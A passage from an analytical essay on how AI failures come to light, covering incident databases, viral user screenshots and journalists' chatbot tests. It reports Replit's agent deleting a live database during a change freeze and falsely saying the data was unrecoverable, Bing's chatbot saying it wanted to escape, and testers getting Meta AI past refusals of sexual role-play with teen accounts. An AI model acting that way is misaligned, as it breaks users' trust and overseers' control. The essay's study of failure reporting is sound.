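The media's 24% share counts only the incidents that the media disclosed first, so it is compatible with the claim that press coverage determines most of what gets into the databases. Hadan and colleagues cite the case of a woman whom a shop's facial recognition system mistook for a banned shoplifter as a disclosure by a victim. A victim can be the first to disclose an incident and still need a reporter to bring it to the attention of AIAAIC's contributors. The 76 cases credited to victims and the public are therefore mostly cases in which somebody complained and a journalist, or someone else with an audience, took notice. Nobody knows how many people complained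 without getting that attention.

"Disclosed" also covers some rather different acts. The examples of disclosure by the public include more than 56,000 South Korean parents opposing a plan for AI textbooks, which is an objection to a policy, not the discovery of a fault. The authorities include data protection regulators that fined companies and a presidential communications office that dealt with a fake video of the Philippine president. A journalist whom a chatbot falsely accused of crimes counts as a victim because the researchers classified people by their part in the incident, not their profession.

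The mix of incidents matters even more, because the 38% for victims and the public may reflect the number of deepfakes more than how AI failures in general are reported. In 78 of the 202 incidents, someone had used AI to make non-consensual images, impersonations or other fake content. About 60 more concerned the use of people's data to train AI systems or run their features. Only 20 involved what the researchers call false, unexpected or disappointing behaviour by an AI system, which is closest to the ordinary sense of a system failing. People who appear in a fake video, or whose friends do, are well placed to notice it, but they would be much worse placed to notice a biased scoring model.

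Some AI incidents have no insiders who could report them, such as when a teenager makes fake nude images of classmates. The three whistleblowers therefore do not show that insiders matter less in AI than in finance, where employees exposed more cases than any other group in Dyck and colleagues' table. The studies also used different sources to identify who first disclosed each case, with Dyck and colleagues going back to the press coverage and Hadan and colleagues using AIAAIC's own summaries. If a summary mentions a newspaper investigation but leaves out the employee who prompted it, Hadan and colleagues would record the newspaper as the first discloser.

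The sample is also incomplete. Hadan and colleagues checked their selection by reading 20 random entries that AIAAIC had not labelled as privacy or ethical issues, and found that 12 fitted their definitions. At that rate, about 250 of the roughly 400 unlabelled entries would have qualified, more than the study included. The researchers saw the same patterns in the 12 and concluded that they had enough data. They may have had enough to identify the types of harm, but 12 cases are too few to show whether the same kinds of people disclosed the omitted incidents.

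The study's breakdown by type of incident contains errors. The researchers credit victims and the public with disclosing 37 incidents of "problematic AI implementation", but the sample contains only 30. The overall totals don't have this problem and are the part of the study worth relying on.

### Six filters between a harm and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass through to enter a database. The harm must happen in a way that somebody can detect. Somebody must recognise it as an AI failure. A record of it must exist and survive, and must reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. The biases at each stage multiply, so moderate differences at each stage between two kinds of harm can produce very different totals.

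Mengesha and colleagues don't estimate the rates, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose two harms each happen 100,000 times in a year. In one, a public chatbot gives a user dangerous advice. In the other, faulty recruitment software rejects a qualified applicant.

| Filter | Chatbot: share that passes | Cases left | Recruitment software: share that passes | Cases left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
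| Someone detects the harm | 80% | 80,000 | 10% | 10,000 |
| Someone attributes it to AI | 90% | 72,000 | 40% | 4,000 |
| A record survives | 50% | 36,000 | 50% | 2,000 |
| Someone reports it publicly | 5% | 1,800 | 2% | 40 |
| The database picks it up | 50% | 900 | 25% | 10 |
| It fits the definition | 90% | 810 | 90% | 9 |

The database ends up with 810 incidents of bad chatbot advice and nine involving recruitment software, although the harms were equally common. The largest gap at any single stage is eightfold, at detection, but together the gaps make a ninetyfold difference. Anyone who looked only at the database would think recruitment software was hardly a problem. They would also get a misleading picture of who discloses AI failures. Users would account for most of the 819 entries because they can copy a chatbot's bad advice and post it, which makes the harm they see more likely to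 reach the database.

Real databases appear to lean in the same direction. Mengesha and colleagues think the failures most likely to be recorded are sudden, dramatic and obviously related to AI, such as a shocking answer from an American chatbot that spreads on social media until the company makes a statement, or a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates. They give a moderate chance to cases of algorithmic bias that people pursue in court, and the smallest chance to slow, diffuse harm to people with little money or influence.

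Li and colleagues mention other gaps. Companies have little reason, and often no legal duty, to publish faults they find while designing and testing their products. Students and employees who use AI against the rules have good reason to hide it. According to Mengesha and colleagues, neither the EU's AI Act nor California's 2025 law on the most advanced models requires publication of the incident reports that companies must send to the authorities. A database that relies on the news would miss these reports unless someone leaked them or a regulator disclosed them.

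Children harmed by AI systems have no direct way to report it. Jiao and colleagues found that all 1,331 incidents in their collection reached the database through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, so it contains no child's own account. Sexualised depictions were the most common specific harm to individual children, with 316 cases, compared with 79 of addiction or compulsive use. The researchers warn that this ranking reflects which harms become public, not which are most common, because dependence on a chatbot develops in private and rarely produces an event that anyone would report. They did not record the country of each incident, but because their sources are mostly in English, they expect the collection to under-represent children in regions with less coverage.

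The self-harm search gives a rough idea of how many failures never reach the databases. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in 2025 chatbots responded badly in about 4 million conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The two databases together held a handful of individual cases. The estimate is uncertain because it rests largely on OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT and assumes that other companies' chatbots and users behave the same way. OpenAI had also measured its error rates on especially difficult conversations, so the true total may well be lower. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, there would still have been 40,000 such conversations.

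The same exercise shows why a rising count of incidents need not mean a system has become more dangerous. The AIID's matches rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The researchers estimate that bad responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while the conversations in which they could have occurred rose from 4 million to 12 million. The rate of bad responses therefore fell from 60% to about a third, even though more people were exposed to them. Mengesha and colleagues have only medium confidence in this result. After allowing for uncertainty in their figures, they estimated a 59% chance that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen.

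### Why a large share does not make a channel effective

A channel's share of known cases depends on how many failures it had a chance to find, and no database records that. The table of disclosers, with victims and the media at the top and whistleblowers at the bottom, therefore doesn't show which channels are best at exposing failures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that users disclosed 60 cases in a database and independent auditors disclosed five. If users encountered 600,000 failures, they disclosed one in 10,000. If the auditors carried out only six audits, they found something worth reporting in five of them. Users would have twelve times as many entries, but a regulator would do better to spend its money on more audits.

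Databases also omit failed attempts, such as audits that found nothing, tips that reporters ignored, and complaints that agencies filed away. Tyler Shultz's first complaint about Theranos, to New York's health department, would not have appeared in a database built from news stories. To find out how often complaints to regulators succeed, a researcher would need the regulators' own files.

The tables also give a leaked document that explains a company's conduct over several years the same weight as a screenshot of one bad answer. Dyck and colleagues could weight fraud cases by fines and settlements, but few AI incidents have led to a payment that researchers could use this way. Richards and colleagues point out that the number of articles on an incident in the AIID depends on how long a contributor kept looking, so weighting by that number would not work either.

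Of the four tests, the databases offer some evidence about detection but very little about proof or explanation, because an entry may rest on an allegation and news reports rarely contain enough technical detail to establish a cause. On consequences, Hadan and colleagues found criticism or public backlash in 111 cases, and legal penalties, investigations, restrictions or corrections in 74. They did not break these results down by who disclosed the incident, so we can't tell from their study whether incidents disclosed by regulators led to change more often than those disclosed by victims.

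Jiao and colleagues, whose collection is more than six times as large, did not code how each incident was reported. They recommend that future studies do so, and argue that if investigative journalism turned out to be the main source, that would be a problem because society would be depending on a small number of specialist reporters. Hadan and colleagues have published their coded data, so another researcher could match who disclosed each incident with the consequences that followed. Victims, journalists and authorities each have more than 40 cases, which might be enough for an informative comparison, but whistleblowers have only three, which is too few.

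## When do users' posts and screenshots expose a failure?

A user's post can expose an AI failure with little other evidence because readers can see the fault in the output itself. They can also send the same prompt and see what comes back, so they don't have to trust the person who posted it. The developer can look up the conversation in its logs. Hadan and colleagues credited victims and the public with 38% of disclosures, but many of those disclosures concerned fake images and other misuse by people. Posts about a system's own answers are a better test of what ordinary users can find.

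In a TikTok trend from October 2026, users told ChatGPT that they were about to delete the app, then posted its reply, a sentimental farewell that drew on their earlier conversations. The News International's *ChatGPT's 'fake goodbye' trend goes viral* (2026) reports that a single repost on X passed 14 million views. Anyone with an account could repeat the test by sending the same message, but each reply used a different person's history, so people could confirm only the general pattern, not reproduce someone else's farewell word for word. That pattern revived worries about flattery, the fault that had led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

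### How quickly companies responded

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter in the style of a young American woman, on Wednesday, March 23, 2016 (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Within hours it repeated users' racist messages and then composed its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Tay posted in public, so anyone could read the evidence. Microsoft issued a statement on Thursday, about a day after the first offensive posts, and apologised on Friday.

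In May 2024 Google opened AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries above its search results, to everyone in the United States. On May 22 a user on X posted the answer to a search for "cheese not sticking to pizza", which recommended mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. Digital Trends reported that the advice came from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. A Google spokesperson called such answers "isolated examples", according to the BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks*. By May 24, two days after the post, Google was disabling the summaries for particular searches by hand, and on May 30 it published an explanation.

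On November 13, 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework about the problems of ageing adults when it called him a burden on society and ended its message with "Please die. Please." His sister posted the message on Reddit. Google told CBS News that the reply was "non-sensical" and broke the company's policies, and that Google had acted to prevent similar ones. CBS had published these comments in *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* by November 15, so Google responded within about two days.

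Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, also answers people in public on X. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic generalisations and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's timeline, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and stayed in place for 16 hours, until the company switched off the chatbot's replies. If the update caused the posts, users had at most 16 hours to complain before xAI acted. The company apologised and explained the cause on July 12.

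Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was documenting his experiment with Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. He had declared a freeze on changes, according to Fortune (2025). In posts on July 18, 2025, reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that the agent had told him nobody could restore the data. He then tried the restore function and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on July 20. He confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund, NDTV reported.

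In October 2026 a player of the online game *Arc Raiders* posted what he said was a message from the game's support staff. It contained about ten separate exchanges, most of them apparently meant for other players, along with prompts that someone had typed into ChatGPT, such as "Create a short response". GamesRadar+'s *Someone's getting fired* reports that the game's maker, Embark Studios, had not answered a request for comment when the article appeared, and that AI-detection tools rated two of the messages as entirely machine-written. The ratings are weak evidence that the message is genuine, because such tools make mistakes and a forger could have used ChatGPT too. If it is genuine, a pasting mistake revealed that the company's support staff were using ChatGPT to answer players.

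In the five famous cases, the company responded within about two days. That is probably much faster than usual, since these cases became famous partly because huge numbers of people saw them. A user with a few dozen followers may post about an equally serious fault and get no response from the company.

### Checking a screenshot

Anyone can alter the text on a web page before taking a screenshot, so the image proves little without other evidence. Google said in *AI Overviews*, its May 30 explanation, that people had shared a very large number of fake screenshots, and that its summaries had never given the dangerous answers being circulated about depression, smoking while pregnant, or leaving dogs in cars.

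By then several news outlets had repeated them. PYMNTS's *Google Scrambles to Fix AI After ‘Glue on Pizza’ Glitch* listed the smoking claim alongside the ones about glue and rocks. Live Science's *Google's AI tells users to add glue to their pizza* described an answer that appeared to suggest jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge to someone who had typed "I'm feeling depressed". Quartz presented the bridge story as real in the same article that reported Google's denial. The denial is probably correct, because Google can check what its own system displayed. But outsiders can't check its records, and Google had an obvious interest in the worst examples being fake.

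Google advised people who saw a screenshot of a bad AI search answer to run the search themselves. This worked for some answers. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* confirmed that the summaries were advising people to eat one to three rocks a day. But *Google scrambles to manually remove weird AI answers in search* (Machine Learning Times, 2024) shows that Google was also removing bad answers as they spread, so a reader who tried the search a day later could get nothing and have no way to tell whether the answer had been removed or faked.

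A failed attempt to reproduce a reply is even weaker evidence with a chatbot, which can answer the same question differently each time. If a reply has probability *p* of appearing on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a threatening reply comes up once in 10,000 attempts and a hundred sceptics each try once, the chance that any of them sees it is only about 1%. They would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance. So although a crowd can quickly confirm a common failure, its failed attempts can't show that a rare one never happened.

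Reddy's sister posted a link to the conversation on Google's own site, which was better evidence than a screenshot. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells user trying to get help with their homework* reports that outsiders could read about 20 earlier prompts there, along with Gemini's ordinary replies. The link made a simple forgery very unlikely. Some people on Reddit still suspected that the user had manipulated Gemini into producing the message, which Reddy denied. Google did not answer CBS's specific questions about whether that was possible, but it told Information Age that it was working to disable sharing of the conversation to protect users. That may have been sensible, but it meant the best public evidence would last only as long as Google kept the page up.

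A genuine screenshot can also mislead if it leaves out what came before. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016) reported that Microsoft found users could make Tay post anything by tweeting "repeat after me" followed by the text. A screenshot of the resulting tweet alone would look like Tay's own words. The missing context doesn't excuse Microsoft, which built the feature, and Tay wrote some of its offensive messages without being asked to repeat anything. But a designer would need to know which kind of message it was to fix the right problem.

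Asking a chatbot about a screenshot of its output does not verify the screenshot. In late 2026, screenshots passed 14.7 million views after appearing to show Gemini threatening to find a user who had kept asking why KFC is called KFC and then mentioned ChatGPT. For Business Today's *Google Gemini’s KFC conversation takes an awkward turn*, reporters asked Gemini whether it could produce such a remark. Gemini replied that it could not and described the screenshots as a staged joke. The reporters rightly did not accept this as proof, since Gemini had no special access to the conversation. Google had not commented, and the screenshots remained unverified.

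### What the Apple Card customers could not see

All of these failures, if genuine, were visible in a single output. The method did not work for the complaints about Apple Card credit limits in November 2019, which were about a difference between two outputs. David Heinemeier Hansson, the entrepreneur whose thread started the complaints, knew that his limit was 20 times his wife's. PaymentsJournal reported that Steve Wozniak, the Apple co-founder, replied that his was ten times his wife's although they had no separate accounts or assets. Both men had compared two people who seemed to have identical finances.

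The New York State Department of Financial Services found that couples like these usually had different credit files, since sharing a bank account does not give two people the same credit history. In some couples only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. Lenders treat a longer and more varied record of repayment as a sign that someone will repay in future. Customers could get free copies of their own credit reports but could not see how the bank's model weighed the information in them. The law required lenders to explain a refusal but not a low limit.

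A thread full of similar stories can't make up for this, because people with the opposite experience have no reason to reply. Suppose that 100,000 couples apply and that one spouse gets a far higher limit in 10,000 of them, the husband in half and the wife in half. If 200 couples answer a thread about husbands with higher limits, readers see 200 cases of husbands getting more, although the lender treats men and women alike. Any thread that asks for examples of one thing has this problem.

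The Twitter complaints led the department to begin investigating that same month, according to *New York DFS Finds Credit Card Underwriter Not in Violation of ECOA* (2021), a summary by the law firm Goodwin. The department looked for intentional discrimination, such as a policy of giving women lower limits, and for neutral rules with unequal results. It compared applicants from the card's launch to the first complaints. On March 23, 2021, more than 16 months after the first tweet, it published its finding of no unlawful discrimination.

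The customers were right about the poor service and the lack of explanations. The department blamed these problems partly on pressure inside the bank to meet a launch date. A false or unproven accusation can therefore still draw a regulator's attention to a real fault. In June 2020 Apple and Goldman Sachs introduced a programme to help rejected applicants improve their credit. By the time of the report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had obtained a card.

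Almost everyone who complained to the department did so because they usually had no trouble getting credit and the result surprised them. Someone whom lenders regularly turn down would have been less surprised by another refusal, and perhaps less likely to post about it. If so, public complaints will tend to miss the people a biased lending model would hurt most.

### Failures that users never post

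Many failures happen in private. In October 2026 a woman wrote on Reddit that her mother had died of colon cancer two weeks earlier, and that she had found conversations with ChatGPT on her mother's phone while cancelling subscriptions. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told Dying Mum She Had 'Years' Left* reports her account. She said ChatGPT had misread medical results and told her mother she was more likely to have years than weeks. She said it had also advised her mother not to hurry to tell her daughter how ill she was, and the daughter came home too late for most of the time they might have had together.

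Some readers doubted the story, and nobody has confirmed it independently. If it is true, it came out only because a relative happened to open the app. The mother couldn't have exposed the failure herself, because she believed the answer. Reddy knew at once that something was wrong with Gemini's message, but a plausible and comforting error gives the user no reason to take a screenshot. Such a conversation may become public later if a family sues and its lawyers submit the chat logs in court, but most families don't sue.

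The person harmed may not be a user. Li and colleagues found that most of the generative AI incidents they studied hurt people who had not been using the system. They cite an earlier analysis of 639 AI incidents of all kinds that found the opposite, so the result may hold only for systems that produce text, images and sound. A person who appears in someone else's chatbot conversation has no transcript to post. Neither does a job applicant whose application a program rejects before any human reads it. She may never learn that a program was involved, so she can complain only that she got no reply.

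### Complaints about ordinary products

A person who complains about an ordinary product usually has the defective object. In August 2016 buyers began posting photographs of burnt Samsung Galaxy Note 7 phones, and on September 2 Samsung stopped sales and offered replacements. The photographs could have been fake, but the charred phones were harder to dismiss, and engineers could take them apart. Thousands of other buyers could hand over phones from the same production runs for comparison.

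The owners who first complained were right about the danger, but they could not discover the cause. Some replacement phones caught fire too, and Samsung abandoned the model in October. After testing about 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries, it announced in January 2017 that the original and replacement batteries, which came from different suppliers, had different faults.

A chatbot's user has only a copy of what it produced. The system stays on the developer's computers, so the developer can repair it for everyone overnight. The developer can also change what outsiders wanted to examine, as Google did when it disabled its summaries one search at a time. Ordinary users can't keep an old version of Gemini for an inspector the way a car owner can keep a faulty part.

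Owning a product doesn't always let a buyer see its harms, either. Smokers handled cigarettes every day, but nobody could be sure that smoking caused lung cancer until researchers compared thousands of smokers and non-smokers. A harm that takes years to appear, or that only a comparison can reveal, is as hard for a buyer to spot as a biased credit limit is for an applicant.

### How posts do on the four tests

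Users contribute most by detecting failures. Google had tested AI Overviews extensively before the launch, using samples of typical searches and a portion of real traffic. Those tests were unlikely to include the question of how many rocks to eat, because almost nobody had asked it. There was little serious writing about it online, and the system based its answer on a satirical article that a geology software company had republished. After the launch, millions of people, some deliberately looking for nonsense, tried questions that the testers had not. Google acknowledged that nothing quite compares with having that many people use the feature.

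Users' posts can prove a failure when the system's answers are public or easy to repeat, but they reveal almost nothing about how common it is. Google said it had found violations of its content policies in fewer than one in 7 million different searches that produced a summary. That figure covers harmful or obscene material, not all wrong answers, and no outsider has been able to check it. But viral screenshots could not contradict it, however many there were, because people don't post the summaries that were fine.

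The companies provided almost all the explanations, and their first ones tended to point to users. On Thursday Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay. By Friday Lee had acknowledged a "critical oversight" by the company. Musk wrote on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Three days later xAI said its own update had mistakenly added old instructions. According to Dataconomy, one of these told the chatbot to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI published Grok's new system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message, but outsiders could not inspect the faulty update. Google never published a cause for the Gemini message.

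When Lemkin questioned Replit's agent, it replied that it had panicked and had run commands without permission. It had also told him, falsely, that he could not recover his data, so there is no good reason to believe its account of its motives. Masad gave the more useful explanation that an agent working on a program still in development had been able to reach the database customers were using. None of the posts showed what any of these companies had known before the failure, because that would have required their internal records.

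Both companies responded quickly, but their fixes differed in depth. Replit began separating development databases from live ones, which should prevent the same accident regardless of why an agent makes the mistake. Google made more than a dozen changes, including limits on the use of satire and forum advice. Yet Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, reported on June 12, three weeks after the first viral post, that the advice about glue was still appearing. She also cited an outside firm that found the share of search results with summaries had fallen from 84% to 15%, a figure Google disputed. If the firm was right, Google had responded to the embarrassment largely by showing the summaries less often.

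## What do journalists find by testing chatbots themselves?

In a journalist's test, a reporter takes on a role or draws up a set of questions, then records and publishes the chatbot's answers. The reporter doesn't have to wait for a failure to happen to somebody, and can pose as a person who would be unlikely to post about it, such as a 13-year-old. The reporter can also plan from the start to return a month later and check whether the company has fixed the fault, which few users who post screenshots do. ProPublica's 2016 study of COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants, was journalism too, but it compared thousands of past scores and is closer to an audit.

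### What a tester has to decide

Before testing a chatbot, a reporter decides what role to play. A reporter can ask a city's chatbot about the city's rules without a disguise. Learning how a chatbot treats children requires opening an account with a false age, and learning whether it will help a bully requires writing as a bully would.

A chatbot's answers vary, so the number of attempts matters. The reporter should also save every conversation in full, including the ones where nothing went wrong, so that other people can see how much pushing it took to get a bad answer. Most newsrooms send their findings to the company before publication, which gives it a chance to point out mistakes and often prompts it to change the product before the article appears. If the company announces a fix, the reporter should finish by asking the same questions again to check whether it worked.

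Reporters often skip some of these steps, and the tests below are convincing roughly to the extent that they didn't.

### One long conversation and ten short ones

In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, saw screenshots from people testing the limits of the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. On the evening of February 14 he talked to it himself for about two hours, as he told The Ringer (2023). The chatbot said its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, and that it was in love with him although he was married, according to Fortune (2023). Roose described the experience on February 16 in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), and the Times published the transcript, about 10,000 words long.

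The next day Microsoft limited Bing's chatbot to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long conversations could confuse the model, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Four days later the company raised the limits to six and 60, My TechDecisions reported. The limits were a quick way to stop conversations before they could go wrong, but they left the model unchanged.

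Because the whole transcript was public, other people could dispute what it meant. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) argued that the chatbot had been playing along with Roose, as an actor in an improvised scene accepts whatever a partner suggests. That is a good reason not to treat the declaration of love as evidence of what the system wanted. It's a poor defence of the product, though, because a chatbot that goes along with a columnist's dark questions may also go along with a distressed user's. We can't tell from a single conversation how often that happened.

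New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to tell business owners about its rules. Reporters at The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, tested it with questions a landlord or café owner might ask. *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reported that the chatbot said bosses could take their workers' tips and landlords could turn away tenants because of the source of their income. Both are illegal, apart from narrow exceptions. The chatbot also told The Markup that restaurants could refuse cash, a practice the city had banned in 2020.

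One reporter got the right answer about housing vouchers, which help poorer tenants pay their rent. Ten staff members then each asked the same question, and all ten got the wrong answer. If the chatbot had been wrong only half the time, the chance of ten wrong answers in a row would have been about 1 in 1,000. Quartz later asked about tenants on rental assistance and got the correct answer. The city may have changed something by then, or Quartz may have been lucky. A newsroom that had asked only once could have reported that the chatbot gets housing law wrong or found nothing to report, depending on which answer it got.

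At a press conference on April 2, 2024, four days after the article, Mayor Eric Adams said the city would fix the chatbot but keep it online. The chatbot's page now warned people not to use its answers as legal or professional advice. When reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes, according to The City (2024), a local newsroom that co-published the investigation.

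The city acted on the reporting only in early 2026, when a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was looking for savings to help close a $12 billion budget gap. A member of his transition team had seen the articles. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported that Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it was costing around half a million dollars. By February 4 the city had taken it down, 22 months after the first article.

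### Testing the fix

After learning that staff at Meta were worried about sexual conversations between the company's chatbots and children, Wall Street Journal reporters held hundreds of test conversations over several months. *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) reported that Meta's main assistant, Meta AI, had taken part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The assistant often refused at first or changed the subject, but testers could regularly get past this by asking it to return to the previous scene.

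Meta called the testing manipulative and the scenario "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", but it still changed its products. It blocked accounts registered to minors from using Meta AI for sexual role-play and restricted explicit audio in licensed celebrity voices. When the reporters tested again shortly before publication, Meta AI still often allowed such role-play when a user merely said they were underage. The fix depended on the age on the account, so it would not protect a child who had signed up as an adult.

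A weakness of the Journal's reporting is that it says the chatbots "often" or "routinely" misbehaved, but not in how many of the hundreds of conversations. An internal note partly makes up for this. In it, a Meta employee wrote that, in the company's own tests, the chatbot would break its rules within a few prompts even after a tester said they were 13. That makes it hard for Meta to call the scenario hypothetical. Meta's internal chatbot rules, which leaked that August, showed more fully what the company had decided to allow. By then the office of the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) had published a letter to Meta, dated May 27, that cited the Journal's findings.

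On January 14, 2026, after an outcry over sexualised images of women and some children, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Six men and three women at Reuters then tested this claim by giving Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asking for sexualised or humiliating versions. They invented stories in which the person in the picture had not consented.

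Reuters' *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between January 14 and 16. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the pictures would be used to degrade the person. On January 27 and 28 Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests. The curbs had some effect, since the public Grok account on X was no longer producing as many of these images, but the chatbot still made them. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests, so it is difficult to argue that any image tool would have complied.

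Grok's rate fell from 82% to 67% between the two rounds. A gap that wide would appear by chance roughly one time in ten even if nothing had changed, so it is unclear from the figures whether xAI had improved the chatbot. The company wouldn't say, and answered Reuters' questions with the message "Legacy Media Lies".

In all four cases, other people had noticed something wrong before the journalist did. Users had encountered Sydney before Roose, and a business owner had already complained about New York's chatbot to the head of a restaurant trade group. Meta's staff knew about the problems with their chatbots, and Grok's were widely known. The reporters mostly contributed proof. Only the Journal could also explain much about the cause, which it learned from people inside Meta.

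### The case against contrived prompts

The usual complaint about these tests is that a reporter can make a chatbot do almost anything. OpenAI made this complaint forcefully in February 2024, after The New York Times had sued it for copyright infringement, with evidence that included many near-verbatim copies of Times articles produced by OpenAI's model. In its motion to dismiss parts of the case, quoted by the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024), OpenAI said that the Times had paid someone to "hack" its products. It said this took "tens of thousands of attempts", prompts that broke the terms of use, and portions of the articles the Times wanted reproduced. OpenAI also argued that nobody could use ChatGPT to get Times articles "in the ordinary course", as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) reported. It accused the newspaper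 of cherry-picking and of not disclosing the settings it used, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says New York Times Used Prompt Hacking for Articles*.

This evidence was gathered for a lawsuit, but the argument is strong and applies to news reports too. A chatbot builds each reply on everything earlier in the conversation, so a tester who pushes for two hours is partly responsible for the result. Tens of thousands of attempts will also turn up very rare failures, and if the tester publishes only those, readers may judge a product by a reply they would almost certainly never see. The company may even fix the fault that made headlines and leave a duller, more common one untouched.

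I think the objection that testers needed many attempts defeats claims about how often something happens, but not claims that it can happen. Whether it took one attempt or 20,000, no model could complete long passages of an article word for word unless it had somehow learned them. OpenAI blamed a bug that it had committed to addressing. But the same evidence couldn't show that ordinary readers were using ChatGPT to avoid paying for the Times.

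Persistence is ordinary use for some of the people that safeguards are meant to stop or protect. Anyone determined to humiliate a colleague with a fake picture will try again after a refusal, and a lonely teenager may well talk to a chatbot for hours. Even Microsoft's reassuring 1% would come to 10,000 conversations in every million. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) describes a report that Meta's contractors used fake teenage accounts to test rival chatbots, suggesting that they saw value in the method about a year after Meta had called the Journal's testing manipulative.

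Reporters can best avoid the objection that they provoked a chatbot's answers by asking plain questions, as The Markup did. Roose published his whole conversation, so readers could see where he had pushed the chatbot. Reuters stated how many requests it had made and how many had worked.

### Three failures in 50 attempts

Suppose a reporter publishes one conversation in which a chatbot gives dangerous advice about mixing two medicines. Readers don't know whether the reporter asked once or 5,000 times, so they can't tell how common the failure is.

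If the reporter decides in advance to ask the question 50 times, each in a new conversation, and three of the answers are dangerous, the best estimate of the failure rate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 17%. If 100,000 people ask the same question, we should expect about 6,000 dangerous answers, and probably at least 1,000. We can also rule out the company's suggestion that this is a one-in-10,000 fluke, because a fault that rare would produce three or more dangerous answers in only about one in 50 million such tests.

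The company announces a fix, and the reporter asks another 50 times and gets no dangerous answers. That is encouraging but not conclusive. If the true rate was 6% and the fix did nothing, the reporter would still get no dangerous answers about 5% of the time. But the first result is also compatible with a true rate of 3%, which would raise that chance to 22%. With 150 attempts instead of 50, the 22% falls to about 1%.

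The 6% figure applies to one question, worded one way, on one kind of account, so it doesn't measure the share of all users who get bad advice.

In a 2026 test, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, wrote a neutral question about each false claim they were checking. They put it to several chatbots just before publishing the fact check and again afterwards. Full Fact counted 39 major errors in five months. The questions were not contrived, since they came from claims the reporters were already checking, but the error rate can't be calculated without the total number of answers.

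In November and December 2025, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence and tested ten chatbots on 18 scenarios, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses, according to ASIS International, so a lucky prompt can't explain the result.

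Journalists' tests can also produce favorable results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes how NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. Unlike the other newsrooms, NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. The chatbots were less likely to leave false claims unchallenged, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

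The dispute over ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, concerned alerts to parents. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts through its Youth AI Safety Institute, some before the launch and some after. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, writes that testers posing as teenagers on new accounts linked to a parent's talked about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour without triggering an alert to the parent. Four alerts did arrive during the broader testing, all from accounts with longer histories.

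OpenAI replied that most of the testing might have taken place before the parental controls were fully active, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). The company said alerts start working only three hours after a parent links an account. Common Sense said some, but not all, of its accounts were inside that window, according to Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026).

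If OpenAI is right about most of the accounts, the finding about alerts is limited to a gap in the first few hours. Knowing how many accounts were outside the window, and for how long, would largely settle this. But the delay can't explain why the chatbot failed to refer users to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it.

### Undercover in a supermarket

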